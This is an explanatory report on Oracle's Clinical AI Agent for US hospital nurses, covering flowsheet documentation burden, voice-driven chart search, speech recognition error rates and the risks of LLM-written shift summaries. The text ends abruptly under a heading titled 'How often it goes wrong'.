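# Oracle's clinical AI agent for US nurses

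## The September 2026 release and the nursing record behind it

Oracle's Clinical AI Agent is an AI assistant inside an electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital keeps patients' records. Oracle Health, Oracle's EHR division, first offered the agent to doctors, mainly to draft their notes. About two years later, on 14 September 2026, it made the agent available to nurses in the United States. They can use it to search and navigate a patient's chart by voice, get a written summary of the chart, and enter observations by speaking.

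Oracle could not simply give nurses the tool it had built for doctors, because doctors mostly write prose in their records, while nurses mostly fill in fields, hundreds of them in a shift. Rossetti (2026), a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, describes nurses as primary contributors to the EHR.

### What Oracle announced

Oracle's release, which Targeted News Service carried the next day, lists three functions in its subheading: "voice-forward chart navigation", "AI-powered acute nursing summaries" and "voice-enabled discrete charting". Acute care here means the care of patients in hospital beds, as opposed to clinic visits. Discrete charting means entering information as separate values in defined fields, such as a pulse of 88 in the pulse field, instead of writing it in a free-text note.

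Hughes (2026) reported in *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*, an article on the news site Healthcare Dive, that the tool works for nurses much as it does for doctors, with adjustments for the nurse's role. Seema Verma, who runs Oracle Health and Life Sciences, said Oracle released the tool because nurses lose too much of the day to repetitive work, looking for information, documenting and coordinating with colleagues.

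*Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026), a trade press article, gives a longer account. It places the functions in the inpatient version of Oracle Health Foundation EHR, the hospital system formerly called Cerner Millennium. According to Pennic, nurses can dictate observations, vital signs, fluid measurements and assessments at the bedside, and the agent sorts them into fields. The summaries give a shift-level overview drawn from clinical notes, doctors' orders, current medications and recent laboratory trends. Nurses can use the search function to call up a test value, a past operation or a care plan without touching the keyboard.

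The description of the three functions is Oracle's own. Oracle's product page also confirms that nurses can capture charting details by voice, and that the data reach the record "in near real time". A hospital executive whose staff were getting the functions early has separately listed shift summaries and voice-based discrete charting among them. The details about hands-free use and the exact contents of a summary come from Pennic's article, which elaborates on a vendor's announcement and adopts much of its tone (the functions are "core operational pillars"). Those details are best read as a description of what the product is meant to do, not as the results of a test on a ward.

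### What a nurse records in a shift

Nurses document mainly in flowsheets. *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (Jacques, Will and colleagues, 2025), a project at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, compares the flowsheet to a spreadsheet. Each column is a date and time, each row is one thing to observe, and the nurse fills in a cell by choosing from a list or typing a value. Some cells accept free text, so a flowsheet can contain both discrete data and prose, but most entries are short and have a fixed place.

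Nurses record much of their shift's work in these grids. Near the start of the shift, the nurse examines each patient from head to toe and records findings on breathing, circulation, bowels, skin, pain and state of mind, along with the condition of every drip line and drain. The nurse also records vital signs (temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation) every few hours on an ordinary ward and far more often in intensive care. For many patients, the nurse tracks the fluids they drink or receive through a drip or feeding tube, and the fluids they lose as urine, vomit and drainage. The software calculates the balance, which a doctor can use to detect that a heart patient is retaining water before the ankles swell.

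The medication administration record lists every dose with its time and route, and gives a reason when the nurse withholds one. In many US hospitals, the nurse makes that entry by scanning the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug. The care plan lists the patient's problems from a nursing point of view, such as a risk of falls or pressure sores, along with goals and the measures the nurses are taking. At the end of the shift, the nurse passes responsibility for the patient to the next nurse in a handoff. Much of the handoff is spoken, but both nurses use the chart to prepare for it and check it.

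A doctor's record, by contrast, consists mainly of narrative notes. The doctor writes a long note at admission, with the patient's history and examination findings, and then usually a shorter progress note each day. In these notes, the doctor reasons from what the patient reports and what the tests show to a diagnosis and a plan.

If a patient becomes short of breath on the night after an operation, the doctor might write three sentences on what happened, the likely cause and what to do about it. The nurse might enter a breathing rate of 24, an oxygen saturation of 91%, two litres of oxygen a minute, the type of tube or mask, the sounds at the base of the left lung and the position of the bed, each in its own cell under 02:10. Half an hour later, the nurse checks again and fills in the same six rows under 02:40. The nurse has then made twelve entries for one episode in one patient, while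 also caring for others.

The doctor's three sentences are easier for software to draft than the nurse's flowsheet entries, because there are many acceptable ways to word them and the doctor reads the whole draft before signing. A flowsheet value has to go in the right row and column, in the right unit, and a wrong number looks exactly like a right one. But the flowsheet is worth the extra effort. Because the software stores 38.4 as a temperature with a time attached, it can plot a fever, compare it with yesterday's and set off an alert, none of which it can do reliably with a sentence.

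Oracle's three functions help with some parts of this record more than others. Spoken charting is for the flowsheet, and Pennic says nurses can dictate observations, vital signs, fluids and assessments. Pennic does not list medication among these, but includes the medication administration record among the structured records that nurses keep in the same article. The summaries mainly help with handoff. Pennic mentions finding care plans by voice, but not writing or updating them. So even if spoken charting worked perfectly, nurses would still enter some of the record by keyboard and barcode scanner.

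### How much of it there is

Most people in the field cite the count by Collins, Couture and colleagues (2018) in *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care*. In that study, nurses made a mean of 633 to 689 flowsheet entries per twelve-hour shift in intensive care and 631 to 875 in acute care, not counting data that came in automatically from devices. That is, on average, one entry every 50 to 70 seconds for the whole shift, including time spent washing patients or phoning the pharmacy.

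Intensive care does not rank highest, even though its patients are sicker. This is probably partly because an intensive care nurse looks after one or two patients, while a ward nurse has four or five. Monitors may also do more of the recording in intensive care, but the effect cannot be large, since automatic feeds from devices accounted for only 5 to 20% of flowsheet entries in the whole sample.

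Newer counts like this are hard to find. In 2026, Rossetti still gives a rate of one flowsheet data point a minute, and Jacques and colleagues cite the 2018 range. The standard figure is thus eight years old, and some hospitals have since trimmed their flowsheets and connected more of their monitors. The number is probably still large, but 875 is not a reliable figure for the current load of an American ward nurse.

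What does exist is a more recent measure of time. Jacques and colleagues took the EHR vendor's own logs for February 2023, which track clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and mouse movements, and found that nurses at NYU Langone spent on average 31.11% of a twelve-hour shift in flowsheets. That is about three hours and 44 minutes. The figure is all the more striking because the hospital system had already been cutting back. During the COVID-19 pandemic it required only critical assessments, and from 2021 it removed entries that staff judged to have little meaning, redesigned flowsheets and merged similar groups of fields for lines and drains. The 31% is what remained afterwards. (NYU Langone's software comes from Epic, Oracle's larger competitor, so the figure says something about nursing documentation in general and nothing specific about Oracle's screens.)

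Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of the time per entry that a voice tool has to beat. If a nurse makes 631 to 875 entries in 224 minutes, each one takes 15 to 21 seconds. The estimate combines data from different hospitals and years, and the time in flowsheets presumably includes reading as well as writing, so an entry probably takes less time than this. Still, it suggests that the typical entry is already quick and that the burden comes from the number of entries. A tool that saves five seconds per entry would save about an hour in a shift, but five seconds of checking per entry would cancel that saving.

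Estimates for all documentation, not just flowsheets, vary more. *Essential Nurse Documentation*, a project description from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), puts nurses' documentation in the EHR at 19 to 35% of their time, against 9% when they wrote on paper. If that comparison is right, the share of time spent on documentation has at least doubled with the move to software. However, electronic records also hold far more than paper ones did, and not all the extra requirements came from the software.

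The NYU nurses' own estimates ranged even more widely, from 10 to 50% of the shift, and many of them thought the amount appropriate. One said that baseline charting usually took five minutes. The 20 nurses were volunteers recruited through a newsletter that goes to about 8,000 nurses, and people in a focus group may be reluctant to contradict each other. Even so, the participants' comments are a useful corrective to vendors' language, because they complained about particular things in the EHR but did not describe the EHR itself as a burden.

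A single percentage for "nurses" is therefore rather doubtful. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, argues against any universal share because logs, direct observation and self-reports measure different things, and because the load is concentrated in certain fields and at certain points of the shift. The review's definition of documentation burden (the time and effort that record-keeping takes from clinical staff) includes finding information, interpreting it and reconciling one part of the record with another, as well as typing. By that definition, Oracle's search and summary functions address the burden just as much as spoken charting does, but unfortunately most of the available numbers cover only typing.

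The complaints from the NYU focus groups point to a limit on what any of the three functions can do. Eight nurses reported having to document the same finding, such as a patient's position or skin condition, in several places. Others objected to prompts for facts already in the chart, such as a COVID vaccination, and to a mouth assessment required for every patient, whether or not it made sense. They felt that some entries served mainly to protect the nurse in case of trouble. Speaking an unnecessary entry may be faster than clicking it, but the nurse still has to make it. NYU Langone limited the mouth assessment to patients on a ventilator or with a tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck), which eliminated the time spent on it for everyone else without any AI. An earlier study that Jacques and colleagues cite found that redesigning flowsheets saved ten minutes a shift.

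### A product built for doctors first

Oracle entered the EHR business by buying the vendor Cerner in 2022 for more than $28 billion, Healthcare Dive reported. It now sells Cerner's hospital system as Oracle Health Foundation EHR. Oracle has also developed a new EHR with AI throughout. When Verma presented it, she said it was not a refurbished Cerner product, because modern technology could not come from "bolting new innovation to something built in the 1990s".

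The nursing functions, however, run in the Foundation EHR, the descendant of Cerner's system. This is possible because the agent itself runs on Oracle's cloud and connects to the EHR from there. Nurses still use the Foundation EHR because hospitals with thousands of staff are slow to change record systems. The agent therefore has to work with flowsheets that each hospital has built up over years, including duplicates.

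Oracle's assistant for doctors was first called the Clinical Digital Assistant. In October 2024 the company presented a second generation, rebuilt on generative AI, and renamed it the Clinical AI Agent (Oracle, 2024). It recorded the conversation between doctor and patient and drafted a note from it within minutes. It could also propose laboratory tests and referrals for the doctor to approve, extract billing codes, and answer spoken questions about the patient's history. Nearly everything about it assumed a consultation, in which doctor and patient sit in a room and say aloud most of what the note will need.

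In 2026 Oracle extended the agent beyond the consulting room in stages. In February the agent began drafting orders for tests, scans, prescriptions and follow-up appointments from the conversation during a visit, according to Oracle's release of 2 February 2026. In March Oracle (2026) extended note drafting to emergency departments and inpatient wards. This was a larger change than it may appear, because a hospital stay has no single conversation to summarise. The software has to combine several encounters with triage notes, earlier notes and overnight events, and distinguish the voices of patient, relatives and staff.

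The August additions are closest to the nursing release. On 19 August 2026, Oracle announced automated coding of doctors' fees, a chart review function that gathers history, medications and results from across the record, and dictation into any text field. It also said that doctors had saved more than 400,000 hours, by its own figures. Chart review clearly resembles the nursing summary, but dictation is only half of what nurses need. A doctor who dictates into a text field has already chosen the field, whereas with discrete charting the software must also work out which fields the words belong in. The doctors' product has no real precedent for this, unless one counts the drafting of orders, where a doctor approves each item.

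Oracle's product page has since grouped all the agents under the name Oracle Health AI Agents, which also covers scheduling, billing and patient questions. Many of the features it lists are still plans. For example, the page describes the agents as "planned" to track which patients are ready for discharge, but it describes voice charting for nurses in the present tense.

### Which hospitals have it

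Very few hospitals have said publicly that their nurses use or will use the agent, and those that have are at different stages of adopting it.

Pennic names BayCare Health System in Florida among the early adopters "evaluating" the agent in working inpatient units. BayCare aims to reduce overtime and the charting that staff do at home in the evening. The article presents BayCare as an example of feedback that "highlights operational relief", but it reports only this aim. It gives no results for BayCare, no number of nurses and no date by which to expect either.

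AtlantiCare, a health system based in Atlantic City, New Jersey, has worked with Oracle on the agent since the early days of the doctors' version. Jordan Ruch, AtlantiCare's chief information officer, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *AtlantiCare cuts documentation time by 50% with Oracle AI* that the nursing functions were being rolled out. He listed conversational search, chart and shift summaries, and voice-based discrete charting. The article is undated but must predate the September release, because it mentions a second wave of installations planned for August. The 50% reduction applies to doctors and other providers in outpatient clinics, and no comparable figure for AtlantiCare's nurses has appeared.

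According to the same interview, AtlantiCare is also installing bedside monitors that send vital signs straight to the EHR and giving nurses mobile devices for charting. In the count by Collins and colleagues, little of the flowsheet data came from devices, so the monitors alone could remove many manual entries. One of the NYU nurses praised this kind of connection. If charting time at AtlantiCare falls, it will be hard to tell how much the voice agent contributed unless somebody measures the effect of each change separately.

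Southwest General in Middleburg Heights, Ohio, plans to use the nursing functions but has not announced that its nurses have started. Its doctors had the agent in 18 outpatient specialties when Oracle announced, in a release of 7 April 2026, that the hospital would add nursing documentation and several other features "as they become available". Those features have since become available. The evidence is weaker for Kern Medical, a 222-bed hospital in Bakersfield, California. Oracle announced in a release of 3 December 2026 that Kern was expanding its relationship with Oracle Health to reduce administrative burden, but that does not by itself mean Kern's nurses have the agent.

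The agent's possible reach is much larger than this short list. Oracle holds 22.9% of the US market for EHRs in acute care hospitals, according to a KLAS Research analysis cited in Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle Health debuts AI-powered EHR designed as a 'voice-first' solution*. That share is shrinking, as Oracle lost a net 74 hospitals in 2024, while Epic gained 176 and reached 42.3%. Oracle therefore has good reason to offer something to nurses, who are the largest group of users in a hospital and whose complaints have some influence on contract renewals.

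The number of hospitals that have taken up the offer is unknown. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle expands healthcare AI customer base* reported Oracle's count of 274 healthcare customers for the Clinical AI Agent in December 2025, but that count covers the whole agent and was made nine months before the general release to nurses. On the same occasion, Oracle's chief executive, Mike Sicilia, told investors that customers get these agents running within weeks and without Oracle's help. That may well be true of note drafting, but it is less obvious for spoken charting, because a hospital would want to check that the agent finds the right rows in its own flowsheets, and AtlantiCare's wider Oracle programme has seven waves.

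Oracle has not published a price for the nursing functions or the number of nurses who use them. Its releases on the agent from October 2024 to August 2026 also do not name the underlying AI models. They refer to the "latest generative AI technology" and "semantic reasoning", which could describe almost any current product. A hospital therefore cannot look up how the model performs in published tests. The model may also change, since Oracle warns on the product page that the nature and extent of the AI assistance "may evolve over time".

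## Searching and moving through the chart by voice

A nurse about to give a potassium supplement may first want to see the patient's last three potassium results. With a mouse, the nurse has to open the results page, find the right group of tests and scroll to the potassium row. With Oracle's agent, the nurse can say "show me the last three potassium results" instead. The software then has to recognise the words, work out the type of request, identify the right patient, search the relevant part of the record and display the results.

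Oracle has documented several of these steps, but in the manual for a related product, Ask Oracle. That is the conversational interface in the newer Oracle Health EHR, while the nurses' functions run in the older Foundation EHR. Ask Oracle and the nurses' functions probably have a lot in common. Oracle's *Introduction* to Ask Oracle says the interface relies on a Chart Review Agent for questions about patients, and Oracle lists an agent of the same name as part of the Clinical AI Agent. Still, details from the manual may not apply to the Foundation EHR.

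### Recognising the words

Users can start a request by saying "Hey Oracle", pressing a microphone button or typing, according to *Conversational Language*, another page of Oracle's manual. Only the first is hands-free, and it works only where someone has enabled it. Elsewhere, a nurse in soiled gloves has to press a button to use voice search, which makes it less useful than Oracle's publicity implies.

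The manual does not explain how the software turns sound into text, but speech recognition systems generally cut the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and use a neural network to estimate which sounds or fragments of words they contain. They then choose the sequence of words that best fits both the sound and the usual patterns of the language. Using these patterns prevents many errors, since "blood pressure" is far more likely than "blood pleasure". However, if a drug's name was rare in the training data, the software may replace it with a more common word that sounds similar, which is why vendors of medical speech recognition train their systems on clinical vocabulary.

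The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word that nobody said. Suppose a nurse says "show me the last dose of hydralazine", which is seven words, and the software writes "hydroxyzine" for the last one. That one substitution makes the word error rate 1/7, or about 14%. But hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, so the nurse gets the history of the wrong drug. If the software had dropped "the" instead, the word error rate would have been the same, but the result would have been correct. A single substitution can also change a number, such as when "the last fifteen hours" becomes "the last fifty hours".

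The measure therefore counts wrong words but doesn't show whether they mattered. It can also make a system seem more reliable than it feels in use. Assuming a word error rate of 5% and independent errors, a seven-word request has a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95⁷). In practice errors cluster in difficult recordings, so the share of affected requests would be lower, and many of the errors would be harmless.

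Speech is hard to record clearly on a hospital ward. Monitors sound alarms, suction and oxygen equipment hiss, the patient in the next bed has visitors, and the nurse may be wearing a mask. An error rate measured in a quiet office does not carry over. An average can also hide differences between speakers. If the software had a word error rate of 4% for nine nurses in ten and 15% for the tenth, whose accent was rare in the training data, the overall rate would still be only 5.1%. A hospital would learn more from testing the software with its own nurses, on its own wards, using the drug names they say, than from any general figure.

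Errors of this kind have put clinicians off speech tools before. *Vanderbilt Electronic Health Record Voice Assistant Supports Clinicians* (Kumah-Crystal, Lehmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2010 study by Hoyt and Yoshihashi of dictation in a military EHR, which found that transcription mistakes were the main reason for abandoning it for 70% of users. Speech recognition has improved enormously since then, so the percentage is mostly of historical interest. Mistakes also matter less in searching than in dictation, because a misheard search changes nothing in the chart and a nurse who notices the mistake can ask again. The mistake is easy to notice when the result is a blank page or a list of the wrong test, but much harder when it is the history of a similar-sounding drug that the patient also takes.

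### From the words to the result

Once the software has the text, it decides what sort of request it is. According to the manual, if a request begins with a phrase such as "show me", "go to" or "pull up", Oracle treats it as navigation and displays the reply in the chart area. If the user asks a direct question, such as "what are their vitals", the reply appears in the conversation area, with links to the source information. So "show me the last three potassium results" should open the results themselves, while "what were the last three potassium results?" should produce an answer beside the chart. A nurse who wants to see the surrounding results, such as creatinine (a measure of kidney function), would do better with the first wording.

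Some direct questions are about drugs in general rather than the patient. One of Oracle's examples is "What is the dosage for penicillin", and a separate agent looks up drug information in Multum, a commercial database. A nurse who asks that question to find out what dose the doctor has ordered for a patient could instead get the usual dose from a reference work, which would be accurate but would not answer the nurse's question. Oracle states that Ask Oracle is not intended to give treatment or diagnostic recommendations, but a reference dose could easily influence what a nurse does next.

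When a request is incomplete, the software can prompt the user for the missing part. According to Oracle's (2025) accessibility report on the Clinical AI Agent for doctors, the dialogue should need only one or two prompts to settle an ambiguity. "Show me the potassium" might need one, since it could mean the blood test, a urine test or the potassium in a drip. The software needs enough detail to find the right result, but too many prompts would make voice slower than the mouse.

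The request "show me the last three potassium results" does not name a patient, so the software must identify the patient from context, presumably from the open chart. Oracle's manual supports this reading, since it says that a user with patient A's records open cannot ask about patient B. Oracle gives privacy as the reason, but the rule also prevents a misheard name in a question from bringing up another patient's results. It does not protect against errors when the nurse has moved to the next bed with the previous patient's chart still open. Oracle says that Ask Oracle can also search for a patient and their encounters. A misheard surname in that search could lead to the wrong chart, especially on a ward with two patients of the same name.

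Oracle says much less about how the software turns the request into a query, an instruction that a database can execute. In its instructions for the Chart Review Agent, Oracle says only that the agent interprets the intent, compares the request with the available data and responds. The software probably works similarly to the Vanderbilt assistant, which mapped the text to commands that the EHR could execute and ran them through FHIR, a standard that lets programs exchange health data. For the potassium request, such a command would specify the patient, the code for potassium in blood, sorting from newest to oldest and a limit of three results.

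Even this simple query involves choices. A ward may have potassium results from both the central laboratory and a nearby blood gas machine, stored under different codes. The laboratory may have corrected a result after reporting it. "Last" could refer to when the nurse drew the blood or when the result arrived, and the latest result by one time may not be the latest by the other. Developers settle such questions in advance, and users rarely learn what they decided.

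The final step is to display the information. According to the accessibility report, the doctors' version mostly shows it on the screen and reads out a summary. Patients and visitors may overhear the summary. A number alone is often not enough. For example, potassium can look dangerously high because blood cells burst in the sample tube, and the laboratory then usually attaches a comment. If the software reads out "6.1" but leaves the comment on the results page, the nurse may phone a doctor about a problem the patient does not have.

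Ask Oracle also displays the filters a user often selects more prominently, and tailors its responses to the user's "like" and "dislike" clicks. This should save some time, but two nurses on the same ward could ask the same question and see somewhat different screens, which would make errors harder for a hospital to reproduce.

### Semantic reasoning and the knowledge graph

Oracle uses the term "semantic reasoning" to explain why its search works. In March 2026, it wrote that its agents "don't just interpret text; they use semantic reasoning to understand clinical meaning". The idea is that the software connects words with medical concepts and those concepts with each other, so a search does not depend on the exact wording in the chart.

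At Oracle's 2025 conference, Seema Verma described a "semantic database" that holds clinical data along with material such as treatment guidelines and coverage rules, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle ramps up agentic AI for healthcare, unveils new features for patients*. The database sits beneath a knowledge graph, which Verma called Oracle's "secret sauce". A knowledge graph is a network in which each point represents a thing, such as a disease, drug or test, and each link represents how two things are related. For example, Verma said the graph lets Oracle's tools treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same thing.

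Linking terms that mean the same thing helps nurses search the chart. If a nurse asks whether the patient has ever had a heart attack, and the only evidence is a 2019 discharge letter that mentions a "myocardial infarction", a search for the words "heart attack" would find nothing. Links between medications and conditions can help too. Oracle (2025) says its agents can tell which medications align with which conditions, so a question about heart medicines could in principle bring up a beta blocker even if no one had labelled it as a heart medicine in the chart.

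But the example is weak evidence that Oracle has something its competitors lack. Standard medical terminologies such as SNOMED CT have listed "heart attack" as a synonym of "myocardial infarction" for many years, and any vendor can use them. Verma's point that Oracle does not have to retrain its models when new data come in is weak evidence too. Any system that looks up the record when the user asks a question, as the Vanderbilt assistant did, can find a potassium result that arrived five minutes ago.

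Interpreting a term is harder for the software than matching its synonyms. "No history of MI" and "father had an MI at 52" both refer to heart attacks, but neither means that the patient has had one. "MI" can also stand for mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. A graph of medical concepts cannot settle these cases, because the meaning depends on the surrounding sentence.

It is also unclear how much of this technology the nurses' search uses. Verma presented the semantic database as the basis of the new EHR, not of the Foundation EHR that the nurses use. Oracle uses the phrase "semantic reasoning" for the agent that works with the older system, so that agent probably does some form of concept matching, but whether it uses the same knowledge graph is unknown.

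### Stored values and written answers

Oracle's *Chart Review Agent* page gives example questions about both structured data ("What is her most recent blood pressure?") and free text in the notes ("What were the findings on the last CT scan?"). The type of data matters more for reliability than whether the nurse speaks or types.

The software can answer the blood pressure question by copying a value from a field. It may copy from the wrong field, the wrong time or, in bad cases, the wrong patient. But if the query is right, the number on the screen matches the one in the chart, and the nurse can see its time and unit.

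Some questions about structured data are less simple. Oracle puts "Is she still taking X medication?" in the same group, but the medication list can show only that an order is active, not whether the patient is taking the drug. A patient who stopped taking the tablets at home a month ago may still have the drug on the list.

A large language model (an AI model trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write language) typically answers questions about free text by reading passages from the notes and composing a reply. The software still has to find the right passages, so every error that can occur in fetching a value can occur here too. The model may also overlook a "not", present a suspicion as a diagnosis, merge two episodes into one, or repeat an old finding that doctors have copied from note to note. It may also produce a fabrication, a statement that nothing in the source supports.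 Summaries of a whole chart have the same weaknesses on a larger scale.

Oracle's example of a question for the Chart Review Agent is "Has the patient ever had a rash from penicillin?" The patient's allergy list might read "penicillin, reaction unknown", while a childhood note records a rash during an ear infection and a recent note records that the patient tolerated amoxicillin, a close relative of penicillin. A good answer would report all three entries with their dates, rather than just "yes" or "no", and leave the judgement to the clinician.

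Oracle's main safeguard is the links to the sources. Healthcare Dive reported in 2025, citing Oracle's chief health officer, Bharat Sutariya, that the newer EHR also clearly identifies AI-generated content and that Oracle describes the data sources, intended use, limitations and risks of each AI capability. If the software reports a rash in 2011, the nurse can open the linked note to check. Links help much less when the answer is "no", because there is no passage to open, and the software may have missed a relevant note, such as a scanned letter from another hospital. "I found no record of a rash" would be safer wording than "no", though a hurried nurse might treat them alike. Links also don't help a nurse who relies on the spoken reply because both hands are busy.

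### The Vanderbilt assistant

Kumah-Crystal and colleagues built their assistant, VEVA, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee before large language models were available for the purpose. They tested it with 14 clinicians from a children's hormone clinic, ten doctors and four nurse practitioners. Each participant used their own words to make requests in six guided interactions: an overview of the patient, the A1C (a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months), weight, blood pressure, preventive checks, and an alert about a thyroid test.

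Afterwards they filled in the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire with a score from 0 to 100. The mean was 81, well above the usual average of 68. Participants agreed most strongly that the system was easy to use (4.5 out of 5) and gave the lowest rating to how well its functions fitted together (3.79). Nine of the 14, or 64%, were willing to use the prototype as it was, on the assumption that improvements would continue. (The abstract says eight, but 64% fits nine.)

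Their criticisms are more informative than the score. Some found the voice "unnatural" and "stunted", and VEVA read the numeral in "Type I diabetes" as the letter "i". It was sometimes slow and misunderstood some requests, but most complaints were about content. Eight participants wanted blood pressure percentiles, because a child's reading means little unless it is compared with those of other children of the same age and size. Nine wanted to drop a glucose estimate that VEVA calculated from the A1C, and eight wanted the overview to include the patient's medications. VEVA could give a clinician too much or too little information even when it recognised every word and fetched the right data.

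The participants liked VEVA despite its errors, and Kumah-Crystal and colleagues suggest that users tolerate some mistakes if a tool is useful enough. That tolerance is encouraging for adoption but slightly worrying for safety, since nurses who get used to small errors may check less carefully for large ones. The study can't show whether this happens on wards, because it took place in one clinic, with guided tasks and no ward nurses. The researchers also state that the effect of such assistants on how well or how fast clinicians search is unknown.

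A language model would probably handle unusual phrasing better than VEVA, but a usability score would not show whether its answers were right. To measure accuracy, a hospital would have to test it on real charts, using questions whose answers clinicians had already established, and count wrong replies separately from refusals. Some questions should be about information that is not in the chart, because a language model is more likely to invent answers to those.

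## Nursing summaries of a patient's record

A nursing summary is a short account of a patient's condition and recent events that the software draws from the chart. A nurse starting a night shift may be responsible for five patients and have met none of them. Before the first round, the nurse has to find out what has happened to each patient, what is due overnight and what to watch for. Most of this information is in the chart, but it is spread across notes, orders, results and flowsheets. The summary is meant to let the nurse start from one screen.

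The summary is mainly for handoff. *Artificial Intelligence in Nurse Handover* (Singh, Ahmed and Nashwan, 2026) says that traditional handoffs often lack a standard form, depend heavily on how each nurse communicates, and tend to leave things out when time is short.

### What a nurse's summary should contain

Pennic lists notes, orders, medications and laboratory trends as the material for Oracle's summaries, but not flowsheets, which contain most of what nurses themselves record. This one-sentence description in a trade article is probably incomplete, but a hospital should ask whether the summaries include flowsheets. It should also ask whether they use the medication administration record, since a list of active medications does not show whether a dose was late or withheld.

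Most of the summaries that Oracle has described in detail are for doctors and their appointments. Oracle's *Summaries*, a page in the manual for the newer Oracle Health EHR, describes six types: for the day's schedule, an upcoming visit, the patient in general, one medication, one problem and a past encounter. None is for a nursing shift. Oracle's instructions for the Chart Review Agent give the example of a visit for a suspected urinary tract infection, for which the software gathers the relevant information from the chart.

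When a patient is in hospital with an infection, a doctor might want to know about earlier infections, which antibiotics failed and how well the kidneys work. The night nurse needs to know that the next antibiotic dose is due at 22:00, that a colleague removed the catheter at 15:00 and the patient has not passed urine since, and that the patient was confused last night and tried to climb out of bed. The catheter's removal is urgent information for a few hours and then hardly matters. A nurse's summary must therefore give much more weight to recent changes and unfinished tasks than a doctor's does.

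HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital chain, took this approach when it developed a handoff tool for nurses with Google. Google Cloud (2023) reported that the model was instructed to prioritize medication changes, laboratory results, fluctuations in vital signs, the patient's concerns and response to treatment. In *Building with Nurses for Nurses*, Ambience Healthcare promises that summaries in its competing product will also cover barriers to discharge. Oracle may separate the two kinds of summary too, since in Becker's Hospital Review AtlantiCare's chief information officer listed "chart summarization" and "shift summaries" as different features.

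### How software builds one

Oracle has not explained how it produces the nursing summaries, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system in detail in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*. They added Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the nursing software of three hospitals in Taipei Medical University's system in Taiwan. When a nurse selects a patient, the software fetches the data for each section of the handover document, sends them to the model with an instruction written for that section, and assembles the replies into a draft. The nurse then edits and confirms the draft.

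The software first has to select records, because the model can summarise only what it receives. The Taiwanese system uses a different time window for each kind of record: eight hours for blood glucose, 24 hours for scans, 48 hours for other laboratory results and six days for bacterial cultures, which take days to grow. Short windows keep the draft short but can hide slow changes, such as a week-long fall in the blood count that may look unremarkable over 48 hours. If there are no scans from the last 24 hours, the model is instructed to write "No radiology reports available", which a nurse could take to mean that the patient has had no scans at all.

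The software next sorts the records by time, and as with the search function, it matters which time it uses. If a doctor mentions a 05:50 blood result in a note at 11:00 and the software sorts by the time of the note, an old result looks new. The layout can also mislead. In the instructions that Chen and colleagues published, glucose readings go newest first but other laboratory results go in chronological order, so a nurse who reads only the top line of each section would see the latest glucose and the oldest potassium.

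The language model then condenses the material by predicting likely words, so it can fabricate a statement that would fit the patient. Developers try to prevent this by telling the model to use only the data provided. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models preserve diagnostic uncertainty, includes an instruction for handoff summaries that also forbids turning hedged statements into definite ones, such as changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

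Such instructions help but do not guarantee anything. In early testing, Chen and colleagues found that the model sometimes supplied an average body temperature that was not in the record. Even after adding safeguards, they considered the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so they took the vital signs away from the model and displayed them directly. They trusted the model more with the prose of scan and examination reports. This division seems sensible for any such tool, including Oracle's. Oddly, the model is not supposed to make inferences, but Chen and colleagues instruct it to generate nursing recommendations, including preventive measures, for the last part of the handover. It is hard to see how it could do that without inferring anything.

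Finally, the software can link the summary to its sources. It can list the records it gave to the model, or it can attach a source to each statement, which is more useful but allows the model to attach the wrong one. In Oracle's newer EHR, each summary links to its sources, and selecting a medication or problem in the summary generates a further summary.

It is not publicly known whether the nursing summaries in the older Foundation EHR show their sources. Pennic does not mention it, and Oracle's product page has only a general promise of "interpretable, explainable AI outputs." The Chart Review Agent gives links with its answers, so the nursing summaries probably do too. A hospital can find out by asking, during a demonstration, to see the source of a particular sentence.

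### What can go wrong

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, has useful definitions of omissions and hallucinations. It defines an omission as leaving out clinically important information that was in the source and was needed for safe care, so leaving out a normal finding that nobody needs does not count. Hallucinations are fabrications, excluding information that follows from the source.

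Summaries can also contain outdated information or emphasize the wrong things, such as by opening with a knee operation in 2015 and mentioning the patient's new confusion in the last line.

One sentence in a summary can combine several of these errors. Suppose a patient's potassium is 2.9 at 06:10, well below the normal range of about 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the doctor orders a supplement, and the nurse gives it at 08:00. At 14:20 the potassium is 4.1, which is normal. At 19:00 the night nurse opens a summary that begins, "Potassium low this morning at 2.9."

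The sentence is true, so a check for fabrications would not flag it. But it is out of date, the summary omits the treatment and the normal result, and putting the sentence at the top gives it too much emphasis. The night nurse may waste time phoning a doctor about a problem the day staff have solved. Worse, a tired doctor who hears "potassium 2.9" might order another supplement without looking at the chart. Too much potassium is also dangerous to the heart, especially if the patient's kidneys are weak.

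This could happen in several ways. The doctor may have discussed the low result in a morning note, while the afternoon result exists only as a number, and a model that mainly summarises notes would favour the morning result. Or the software may have generated the summary at noon and not updated it. A link to the source helps nurses catch fabrications, but it would not help much with an omission like this one, because the nurse would open it, see 2.9 at 06:10 and conclude that the summary was right.

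A better summary, only slightly longer, would read "Potassium 2.9 at 06:10, supplement given 08:00, 4.1 at 14:20." Developers could also add a fixed rule that whenever the summary mentions a laboratory value, the software copies in the latest value for that test from the database.

### How often it goes wrong

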